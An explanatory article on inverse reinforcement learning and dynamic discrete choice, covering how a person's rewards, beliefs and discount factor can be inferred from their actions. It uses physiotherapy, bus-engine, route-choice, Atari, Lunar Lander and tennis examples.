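# Inferring a Person's Rewards, Beliefs and Discount Factor with Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Why Inference Is Not Intervention

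## What does it mean to describe a person as solving a decision problem?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from a record of their actions. Some versions also infer what the person believes, or how patient they are. The name comes from machine learning, but economists had earlier developed much the same methods, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Both fields assume that the person acts as though solving a decision problem, taking at each moment the action whose consequences, now and later, look best to them. Under this assumption, an observer can work backwards from the actions to the problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million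 trips.

Explaining how a person decides is a different task from changing how they decide. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note that IRL infers the parts of a person's decision problem but does not intervene on the parts that keep the person from their own goal. Both tasks need a description of the person, and they use the same one.

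### A patient who skips the exercises

A physiotherapist prescribes daily home exercises for a patient with an injured shoulder. The patient says they want the shoulder to recover, but skips the exercises most days. Such patients are common. In *A physiotherapist-led biopsychosocial education and exercise programme*, a feasibility study of people with chronic back pain in Ghana, most patients attended at least nine of twelve clinic sessions, but only four (about 15%) fully followed the home programme. Patients blamed work, family commitments and neighbourhoods that were bad for walking.

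Nofshin and colleagues use physiotherapy as their main example, and they describe the patient with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It has five parts:

- The states, written s, are the situations the patient can be in. Here they form a chain that runs from no progress to a rehabilitated shoulder, with one more state for having given up.
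- The actions, written a, are the options in each state: do today's exercises or skip them.
- The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and action. Exercising tends to move the patient along the chain, while skipping risks a slide backwards or giving up altogether.
- The reward function R(s, a) is a number for how good or bad a state and action are for the patient at that moment. Exercise has a negative reward, because it hurts and takes time. A working shoulder has a positive one.
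- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for about a third of its size. With γ at 0.5 it counts for a thousandth.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything in the patient's history that still matters. "Reward" also has a technical meaning, which covers pain, boredom and pride as well as payment. A policy, π(a | s), describes the patient's behavior by giving the probability of each action in each state.

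In an example with invented numbers, the patient is ten sessions from recovery, and each session moves them exactly one step closer. Each session causes 1 unit of discomfort, and recovery is worth 20 units. Skipping causes no discomfort and makes no progress. If γ is 0.95, recovery is worth 12.0 today and the discomfort of the ten sessions totals 8.0, so the patient exercises. If γ is 0.8, recovery is worth only 2.1 today and the discomfort totals 4.5, so the patient skips. Skipping is then the correct solution to the problem as the model describes it, but exercising would be correct if recovery were seven or fewer sessions away.

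### From the problem to the behaviour

Adding up one plan by hand works for a short chain without chance in it. Once outcomes are uncertain there are far too many plans to compare, and the usual tool is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state is what the best available action brings at once, plus γ times the value the person can expect from wherever that action leads. In symbols:

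$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and choosing optimally from then on. V appears on both sides of the equation, so one can solve for it by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single answer. For the patient with γ at 0.95, the state one session from recovery has value −1 + 0.95 × 20 = 18, and the state before it has −1 + 0.95 × 18 = 16.1. Continuing back in the same way gives 4.0 for the state ten sessions from recovery.

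The forward problem is to compute a policy from R, T and γ in this way. The inverse problem is to start from the policy, or from a finite record of states and actions, and find which R, T and γ could have produced it. There may be more than one answer. For example, a patient with a γ of 0.95 who finds the exercises twice as unpleasant would skip them, just as the patient with the lower γ does. Most methods for the inverse problem include solving the forward one. They start with a guess at the unknown parts, compute the resulting policy, compare it with the record and adjust the guess.

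### Why the model needs noise

The Bellman equation implies that, barring exact ties, each state has one best action, and a person who solves the decision problem takes it every time. If a patient exercises on Monday but skips exercise on Tuesday in the same state, that one inconsistency in the data is enough to rule out every choice of R, T and γ.

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. If mileage is all that matters, the optimal rule is to replace an engine once it reaches a certain mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust took this to mean that Zurcher knew things about each engine that the odometer did not show. He rejected the easier fix of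 adding a random error to each predicted choice as inconsistent, because the model would then assume both that Zurcher optimises and that he strays from the optimum at random.

So Rust gave each action a hidden extra reward, which changes every period and which the person sees but the observer does not. The patient slept badly, say, or has the afternoon free. The person still picks the best action, hidden part included, but to the observer the choice looks random. If the hidden rewards follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the probability of each action has a simple form known as the softmax rule:

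$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and σ sets how noisy the choice is. As σ approaches zero the person always takes the best action; as it grows without limit they choose evenly among all of them. The values have to change as well, since the person's future choices will depend on hidden rewards too. The maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a smoother function, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

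$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

Q is defined as before. The soft value exceeds the value of the best action by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions. This surplus is the value of having a choice, because someone who will see tomorrow's circumstances before deciding can take advantage of them.

With σ at 0.1, the patient whose γ is 0.95 exercises on about 86% of days when ten sessions from recovery, and on more than 99.9% when one session away. The patient skips more often early on because, by their own calculation, delaying a distant recovery by one day loses very little value. A single missed day is therefore weak evidence about this patient. Ten missed days in a row at the start would be much stronger evidence, because this patient has about a two-in-a-billion chance of missing all ten, while the patient with γ at 0.8 would almost certainly miss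 them. Noise makes inference possible because an unlikely action counts against a hypothesis by a definite amount instead of ruling it out. Noise also lets an observer learn more. In Rust's threshold model, Zurcher's behaviour reduced to a single threshold, from which an observer could estimate at most one feature of his costs. With noise, the way replacement becomes more frequent as mileage rises gives information about several features.

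### What is true and what the person believes

So far the example has treated two versions of T as one. The true transitions determine what happens to the shoulder, while the believed transitions enter the patient's Bellman equation and so determine what the patient does. If the patient with γ at 0.95 falsely believes that a session helps only half the time, they put the value of recovery today at 7.4 and the burden of the sessions at 12.6. The patient therefore skips, although every session would have moved them forward.

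Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a method on this difference in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They argued that behaviour that looks poor in the real world may be close to optimal under the person's own model of how the world works. They cite research on intuitive physics which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging the path of a thrown object. A tennis player who makes this mistake can hit the ball into the net while wanting to get it over. An observer who assumes that the player's beliefs are true will infer the wrong reward.

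R and γ have no second version of this kind. Recovery statistics could show the patient that a belief about exercise is false, but no measurement of the shoulder would show that the exercises are less unpleasant than the patient finds them, or that γ ought to be 0.95. These two quantities belong to the person. (Whether a person can still be wrong about them in some other sense is a question in ethics.)

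Researchers differ in how they handle the believed transitions. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which lets them estimate T from what actually happened. Nofshin and colleagues make a similar assumption about their patients, and let only the rewards and the discount factor differ from person to person. With T fixed this way, the patient who wrongly believes that exercise seldom works must be modeled as impatient or as hating exercise. This matters to a physiotherapist because the patient with the false belief may need only information.

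### Where the inverse problem came from

Control engineers posed the inverse problem first. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints on it, looked for the criteria that would lead to that policy, and found them in some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) gave a full analysis for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs. He wanted to find every criterion for which a given control law, a rule that sets a machine's controls from its measured state, is optimal. Within this class, a stable control law is optimal for some criterion only if it passes a test on the strength of its feedback at every frequency, and some stable laws fail. Calling a system an optimiser can therefore be an informative claim, provided that one first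 restricts what it might be optimising.

Rust applied the problem to human decisions and called it the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research. He used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs implied by Zurcher's replacements, including the goodwill lost when a bus broke down, which did not appear in any accounts. The name inverse reinforcement learning came into use with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and to let a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it.

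The two fields developed separately and explain noise differently. In the economists' version, as with Zurcher, the person always takes the best action, but the observer cannot see part of the reward. In the standard machine-learning version, no part of the reward is hidden in this way, and the person's reward includes a bonus for unpredictability equal to σ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Maximising expected value plus that bonus gives choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q/σ), which is again the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust conclude that the two models yield the same choice probabilities and the same soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this step by step for hidden rewards that average zero, with σ set to 1, and adds that no record of states and actions could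 distinguish the two models.

An observer can therefore use either field's methods without deciding why the patient skipped on Tuesday. The interpretations still differ, and the economists' is more plausible for a person. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. But the economists' hidden-reward account makes the strong assumption, as Rust admitted, that the hidden rewards are drawn afresh each period, given the state the observer can see. A sore shoulder that flares up for a fortnight violates this assumption. The patient skips throughout, and an observer whose model has no state for pain will attribute the missed days to the patient's rewards, beliefs or impatience.

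## How is a person's reward function inferred from what they do?

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer knows how the world responds to each action and how heavily the person discounts the future, and must infer only the reward function R. Nearly all the methods in this section start from this version. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them, and the main methods differ mostly in that rule.

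### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell, in 2000, described every reward function that would make the observed policy optimal, and then picked one. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. In each state, the person's action must be worth at least as much as any alternative a. For a fixed policy the values are a linear function of the rewards, so this requirement becomes a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative:

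$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

T_π is the table of transition probabilities under the person's own actions, T_a is the same table if they took action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives the values, and the first bracket compares where the two actions lead.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes every action equally good. To get a more informative answer, Ng and Russell chose the reward that maximised the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty on large rewards. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. But people's preferences need not be strong, so this method may infer that a patient who only just prefers exercising to skipping is keen to exercise.

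Inconsistent behaviour is a worse problem. Suppose a patient's exercises come in two-day courses, and the patient must exercise on both days to complete a course. Over twenty courses, the patient exercises on both days in seven, on the first day only in two, on the second day only in three, and on neither day in eight. Suppose also that the patient's reward depends only on the discomfort of each session, with weight θ₁, and on completing a course, with weight θ₂. If the patient always chose optimally, all four patterns would have to be equally good. Skipping both days is worth zero, so a single session must also be worth zero, which makes θ₁ zero. Then θ₂ must be zero too, so the only reward consistent with optimal choice is one in which neither discomfort nor completing a course matters to the patient.

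### Matching what the person accumulates

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), found a way to imitate a person without settling which reward is the right one. They described each state and action by a few numbers called features, written φ(s, a), and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(s, a). In the example, one feature is 1 whenever the patient does a session, and the other is 1 when a session completes a course. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the person's expected total reward then depends on their behaviour only through the expected discounted feature counts, μ:

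$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \theta \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

An imitator whose feature counts equal the person's earns the same reward as the person, whatever the weights θ are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the person earns more reward than every policy found so far, by the largest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats. When no weights give the person a clear margin over every policy in the set, some mixture of those policies comes close to matching the person's feature counts.

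With γ at 0.9, a session on the first day adds 1 to the patient's discomfort count and one on the second day adds 0.9. Over the twenty courses, the discomfort count averages (7 × 1.9 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.9)/20 = 0.90 and the completion count averages 7 × 0.9/20 = 0.315.

Matching such counts may be enough for a robot that has to copy a driver, but a physiotherapist cannot learn from it what the patient values, because many policies and many weights fit the same counts. For example, a policy with sessions on both days in 35% of courses, on the first day only in 23.5%, and on neither day in the rest matches this patient's counts exactly, but it never produces a course with a session on the second day only.

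### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as the record shows, using a noisy choice rule such as softmax. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives the posterior:

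$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)$$

We can compare two hypotheses about the patient, with σ set to 1. Under the first, a session has a reward of −1 and completing a course has a reward of 2, so θ is (−1, 2). Under the second, the patient is indifferent and has a 50% chance of exercising each day. The softmax policy for the first hypothesis gives probabilities of 35% for exercising on both days, 13% for the first day only, 14% for the second day only and 38% for neither. The indifferent patient would produce each pattern 25% of the time. Over the twenty courses, the record is about 14 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Because the record is short, the observer's prior still matters a good deal. An observer who began with even odds should now give the first hypothesis a probability of 94%, while one who began at 10% should give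 it 62%.

The posterior shows how uncertain the reward remains given the person's recorded behavior, which a single best guess does not. Finding it takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving the decision problem again. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments.

### Maximum causal entropy

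Brian Ziebart, with colleagues in 2008 and in a thesis of 2010, went back to feature matching and added a rule for choosing among the policies that match. The rule is to take the most random one, on the grounds that any other would assume something about the person that the feature counts do not support. Written D, the record supplies the constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

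The quantity to maximise is the causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given what the person knows when they act. Ziebart's 2008 version measured the randomness of whole paths, including randomness that comes from the world. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that a policy could then score well just by heading for unpredictable places. Gleave and Toyer give the example of someone choosing between a long, safe path and a shortcut that may end badly. The older version can make the shortcut look attractive, as if the person could control how the risk turned out. The two versions agree when the world contains no randomness.

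To solve the constrained problem, we give each feature a Lagrange multiplier that weights any mismatch between the policy's count of that feature and the record's. If θ is the vector of multipliers, the best policy for a given θ maximises θ · φ plus the entropy bonus. This policy is the softmax decision-maker of the previous section, with σ set to 1 and θ · φ(s, a) in place of R(s, a).

The Lagrange multipliers appear exactly where reward weights would, so the observer interprets them as the person's reward weights. Gleave and Toyer call this interpretation only "somewhat" justified, because it relies on the resemblance between the soft Bellman equation and the ordinary one.

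It remains to find the θ at which the counts match. The direction in which to move θ is the difference between the counts in the record and the counts that the current θ predicts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mu_{\text{observed}} - \mu_{\text{predicted}}$$

If the patient completes more courses than the current weights predict, the weight on completion should go up. L is the logarithm of the probability of the record, with later actions counting for less when γ is below 1. The weights that match the counts therefore also best explain the record, at least when the record is large. This second justification still holds when the reward is not a weighted sum, and researchers have used it to replace θ · φ with neural networks.

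The algorithm repeats three steps until the counts agree:

1. Backward pass: working from the last day to the first, compute V, Q and the softmax policy for the current θ.
2. Forward pass: follow that policy from the starting state and add up the discounted features it should produce.
3. Update: add to θ the observed counts minus the predicted ones, multiplied by a step size.

For the patient with the two-day courses, both weights start at zero. The backward pass therefore gives the two actions equal value in every state, and the policy assigns probability one half to exercising each day. In the forward pass, the predicted discomfort count is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the predicted completion count is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. The observed counts were 0.90 and 0.315, so the gradient (observed minus predicted) is (−0.05, +0.09). With a step size of 1, the new weights are −0.05 for discomfort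 and +0.09 for completion.

With the new weights, a patient exercises on the second day with probability 51% after exercising on the first, and 48.8% after skipping it. The predicted counts move to 0.946 and 0.228, both slightly closer to the record. After many more rounds, the weights settle at about −1.12 and 2.21, so the reward for completing a course is roughly twice the penalty for one session. The model then predicts the four patterns in 35%, 12%, 13% and 40% of courses, compared with 35%, 10%, 15% and 40% in the record.

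### The methods on real roads

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared descendants of all these methods on the same data. Their decision problem has 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are turns. They trained on the 110 million trips mentioned earlier and tested on trips from later dates, counting a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. In nine test cities, with the best reward model for each method, the shares of correct routes were:

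| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Margin | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian (most probable reward only) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues' hybrid | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hybrid assumes the traveller chooses by softmax for the next ten steps and takes the single best route after that. It trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may also describe people better, since travellers may weigh many options nearby and approximate the rest. Still, it beat the next-best IRL method by less than half a percent. A richer reward function helped far more. The hybrid got 45.5% of drives right with a simple weighted sum of road features, and 50.3% after adding a neural network and a separate adjustable number for each stretch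 of road, 360 million parameters in all.

The worldwide driving model raised exact route matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9% over the hand-tuned baseline. For two-wheelers, which had no worldwide data, the gain was 24.1%. These are large improvements for a product of this size, although the best model fails to match about half of all routes exactly.

A learned reward can reflect errors in the data as well as a person's preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never shut. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour by putting a large bonus on the gated stretch. The bonus made up for the map's error rather than reflecting a liking for that stretch. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) caution that a flexible reward can absorb errors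 in the data and options that were never available, and that matching people's paths is different from recovering their preferences. The distinction hardly matters for recommending routes, but such a reward would mislead anyone who wants to know what drivers value.

### People who are bad at getting what they want

The same thing happens when the error is in the person instead of the map. Softmax choice allows for random slips, but if someone makes the same mistake every day, the methods so far will treat the mistake as something the person wants. More data of the same kind does not help, and the observer needs some information about how good the behaviour is.

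Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got this information from rankings. Their method, T-REX, starts with a set of attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best, and trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that better attempts have higher totals. If r(s) is the network's reward for state s, the probability that attempt j ranks above attempt i is:

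$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}$$

A single ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward. Because the reward only has to rank better attempts above worse ones, it can favour behaviour better than any of them. After the network learns a reward, a separate reinforcement-learning program practises the task to maximise it.

Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. For each game they used twelve attempts by a partly trained program, ranked by true score, and hid the score display from the network. T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best attempt, but in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored zero, against 13,235. A high score did not always mean that the learned reward was accurate. In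 Q\*bert the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet T-REX went from 800 points to over 32,000 with a repeatable trick that appears in none of the attempts.

Most of this evidence comes from programs, and the results with people were weaker. When T-REX learned from attempts by novice human players, it beat the best attempt in three of five games. When paid workers ranked the attempts, they judged 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best attempt in five of eight games. A patient could probably rank their own weeks in a similar way, which would provide a second source of evidence about what they want, separate from what they did.

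Rankings don't help when several people are equally flawed in different ways. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, handle this case by loosening Ng and Russell's inequalities. The observer states a bound on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone is within their bound. Kim and colleagues call these functions the feasible reward set. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that if the people together cover enough of the problem, the set shrinks towards the rewards that make the truly best policy optimal, even if no individual comes close to that policy.

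They tested the feasible-set method on a 20-by-20 grid with twenty shortcuts, where each simulated person knew of only one shortcut and walked past the rest. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so zero is ideal. As the number of people rose from one to twenty, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for maximum entropy it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Nineteen in twenty people ignored any given shortcut, so their pooled behaviour gives little evidence that shortcuts are valuable. In a test on a small language model, with five demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools, the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, against 32% for maximum entropy.

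The method depends heavily on the stated bounds. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This is reasonable for a task with a known measure of success, but it is harder to see how it would work for a patient whose aims are what we are trying to infer. The feasible set also usually contains many rewards, so Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most, which is again a margin rule.

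### People who plan only part of the way

Another approach is to model how the mistakes arise. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person looks ahead only until a limited search budget runs out. The person then carries out a partial plan towards the most promising situation they found, and plans again from there. The search budget and the order in which the person explores options both vary at random. Such a person can want a goal, work towards it sensibly for a while, and still end up somewhere from which they cannot reach it.

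The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan the person might be following. When the person takes a new step, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the others. The observer extends a plan only when the person reaches its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

One of the tests was a maze with three gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so wasting one can make a gem permanently unreachable. Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge which gem a player was after, at intervals through ten games, six of which went badly in some way. Their method's estimates correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, against 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one game the player set off, then turned back for a second key. People inferred that the player was after a different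 gem, and so did the new method. Bayesian IRL still favoured the original gem, because its softmax noise model treats undoing a step as a fairly likely accident.

A quarter of the way through the simulated maze games, the method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for Bayesian IRL. By three quarters of the way through, Bayesian IRL was slightly more accurate, 80% to 74%, but it had been given the whole route in advance to guide its computation. Without that help it did no better than chance, because the maze has around 100,000 states and the computation never converged. On a taxi problem with only 125 states, ordinary Bayesian IRL did converge, and three quarters of the way through it was more accurate than the new method, 92% to 67%. The new method's advantage therefore comes partly from needing less computation and partly, mainly early in a game, from accounting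 better for mistakes. When five real people played the maze game, the new method was right 79% of the time. These are small samples, and the observer always had a short list of possible goals that included the right one.

### What the observer has to know already

Ng and Russell's inequalities, the feature counts, the Bayesian likelihood and both passes of the maximum-entropy loop all contain T and γ. These methods take both as known and assume that the person's beliefs about T are correct. Barnes and colleagues could safely make these assumptions about T because a turn leads where the map shows, and they set γ to 1, so the last minute of a trip counts as much as the first. Tan and colleagues give the player a correct model of the maze. Brown and colleagues' reward step is a partial exception because it needs no transition model, but the program that later maximises the reward must be able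 to train in the game. Kim and colleagues' version for large problems uses the recorded transitions instead of a known T, but still fixes γ.

Any mistake about T or γ causes an error in the inferred reward. With γ at 0.9, the weight inferred from the 20 two-day courses for the discomfort of a session was −1.12. If the observer assumes instead that γ is 0.5, the same record gives −0.85, because a patient who is that short-sighted and still exercises this often must mind the sessions less. The weight on completing a course barely changes with γ, but it would double, from 2.2 to 4.4, if the patient believed that the second session completes a course only half the time.

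## How can we infer what a person believes their actions will do?

A false belief about what an action does can look like a dislike of the action, as with the patient who thought a session helped only half the time. It can also look like random noise.

Noise and false beliefs produce different patterns of error. Under softmax choice, errors become rarer as they lose more reward, and each one is independent of the last. A false belief leads to the same error every time, even when the error loses a lot of reward, and the belief carries over from one goal to the next. A driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice will brake too late on the way to work and again on the way home.

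The evidence for what a person believes has to come from their choices, because recorded outcomes show what happened and not what the person expected. In the example of the two-day exercise courses, suppose a patient who has done the first session goes on to do the second three times out of four. With σ at 1, softmax choice implies that the second session is worth log 3, or about 1.1 units, more to the patient than skipping it. If the session causes discomfort worth 1.1 units, its expected benefit must be 2.2. That benefit is the value of a completed course multiplied by the patient's estimate of the chance that the second session will complete it. If the physiotherapist knows that a completed course is worth 4.4 units to this patient, the estimate must be one half.

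### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues use this kind of calculation in their method. They record a person doing several training tasks whose rewards the observer knows, such as steering to a series of marked targets. They assume the person chooses by softmax, with σ set to 1, using believed transitions T̂ that may differ from the true transitions T. Each task i has its own reward R_i and so its own values Q_i, but T̂ is the same in all of them. They also assume that T̂ stays fixed during the recording, which is reasonable for someone who has practiced a little but still finds the controls confusing.

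If the Q_i are the values of a person who believes T̂, they must satisfy the soft Bellman equation with T̂ in it. The amount by which they fail to do so is the Bellman error:

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

Ideally, one would find the Q_i and T̂ that make the recorded actions most probable while keeping every Bellman error at exactly zero. Reddy and colleagues replace that strict constraint with a penalty:

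$$\min_{Q,\,\hat T}\; -\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

D_i is the record for task i. The first term favours values that explain what the person did, and the second favours beliefs under which those values make sense. ρ sets the balance between them. Because the computer adjusts Q and T̂ together, it doesn't need to re-solve the whole decision problem for every candidate belief. When there are too many states to check, it computes the Bellman error at a random sample of them.

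One training task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do. If they always head for the same target, we could explain their choices by saying they believe every action they choose leads straight there. This explanation fails when the tasks have different targets, because the same button pressed in the same place cannot lead to all of them.

Even observing a person on many tasks may not fully determine what they believe their actions will do. On a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, a policy has 147 free probabilities, while an unrestricted table of beliefs has 9,408. Records for all 49 possible targets would supply at most 7,203 numbers, too few to determine every entry in the table. Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried a restricted version, in which the person knows what effects are possible but may be wrong about which action has which effect. This reduces the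 number of unknowns to 588.

They first tested the method on simulated users to whom they had given false beliefs. On the 7-by-7 grid, these users mixed up what the four direction buttons did. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The restricted version helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere on the grid, but gave uneven results when it varied from square to square.

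In another test, the user had to use arrow keys to move an object to a target. The keys controlled the object's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its velocity and that inertia did not exist, so the object kept swinging past the target or flying out of bounds. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs.

In a third test, Reddy and colleagues learned a simulated user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs in a maximum causal entropy algorithm to infer the reward in a new task. The algorithm recovered accurate rewards, but it failed when they instead assumed that the user's beliefs were true.

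### Doing what the person meant

An inferred belief can also be used to help someone in the middle of a task. When the user takes an action, written aʰ, the system works out what the user expects to happen next and then carries out whichever action will really have the most similar effect:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat T(\cdot \mid s_t, a^h_t) \,\big\|\, T(\cdot \mid s_t, a)\big)$$

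D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a user presses "left" on a controller whose left button moves the cursor down, the system presses the button that moves it left. To do this, the system only needs to know what the user expects from the next step, not where they are going.

Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags can be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. After a short practice, everyone played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between players. The assistance relied on beliefs inferred from earlier players' unassisted rounds. To infer those beliefs, the researchers compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find which made the players'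 actions closest to optimal. The game's speed mattered far more than any other setting, and the best explanation was that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did.

With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players increased their actions from 18 to 84 a minute, which let them steady it with quick bursts of different thrusters. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Without assistance, players rated their intuitive understanding of the game's physics at 4.58, above the midpoint, but rated "I didn't crash" at 1.17.

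The assistance clearly helped, but the study is weaker evidence about what the players believed, because nobody measured their beliefs separately. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs, but cannot react in time, might also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The study had no condition in which the system merely slowed the craft for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the inferred belief.

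The system does not change the player's belief. Without the assistance, the player would presumably make the same mistakes again, and might even hold the belief more firmly, because the craft had been behaving as they expected. Correcting the belief would require teaching, which is a different kind of intervention. This sort of translation can't help the physiotherapy patient, because no one can carry out a more effective action on the patient's behalf when the patient decides to skip a session.

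### What tennis professionals believe about their serves

In sport, people make decisions outside the laboratory for a known reward. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies where elite men aim their serves. It assumes that a server wants to win the service game, the run of points in which he serves, and gives a win a reward of 1 and a loss a reward of 0. He can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. We then have to infer how likely he thinks each serve is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does.

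These probabilities may vary with the score and the directions of the last two first serves, which makes 298 situations and 1,788 probabilities. Most pairs of players had only 100 to 200 recorded service games, so Anderson and colleagues used a formula with 32 adjustable numbers instead of estimating each probability separately. They estimated the probabilities in two ways for each of ten server-receiver pairs. They fitted the first set only to the outcomes of the serves. The second set also had to make the server's choices close to optimal, so they treated it as an estimate of his beliefs. If a server has accurate beliefs and plays optimally, the two sets should be roughly the same.

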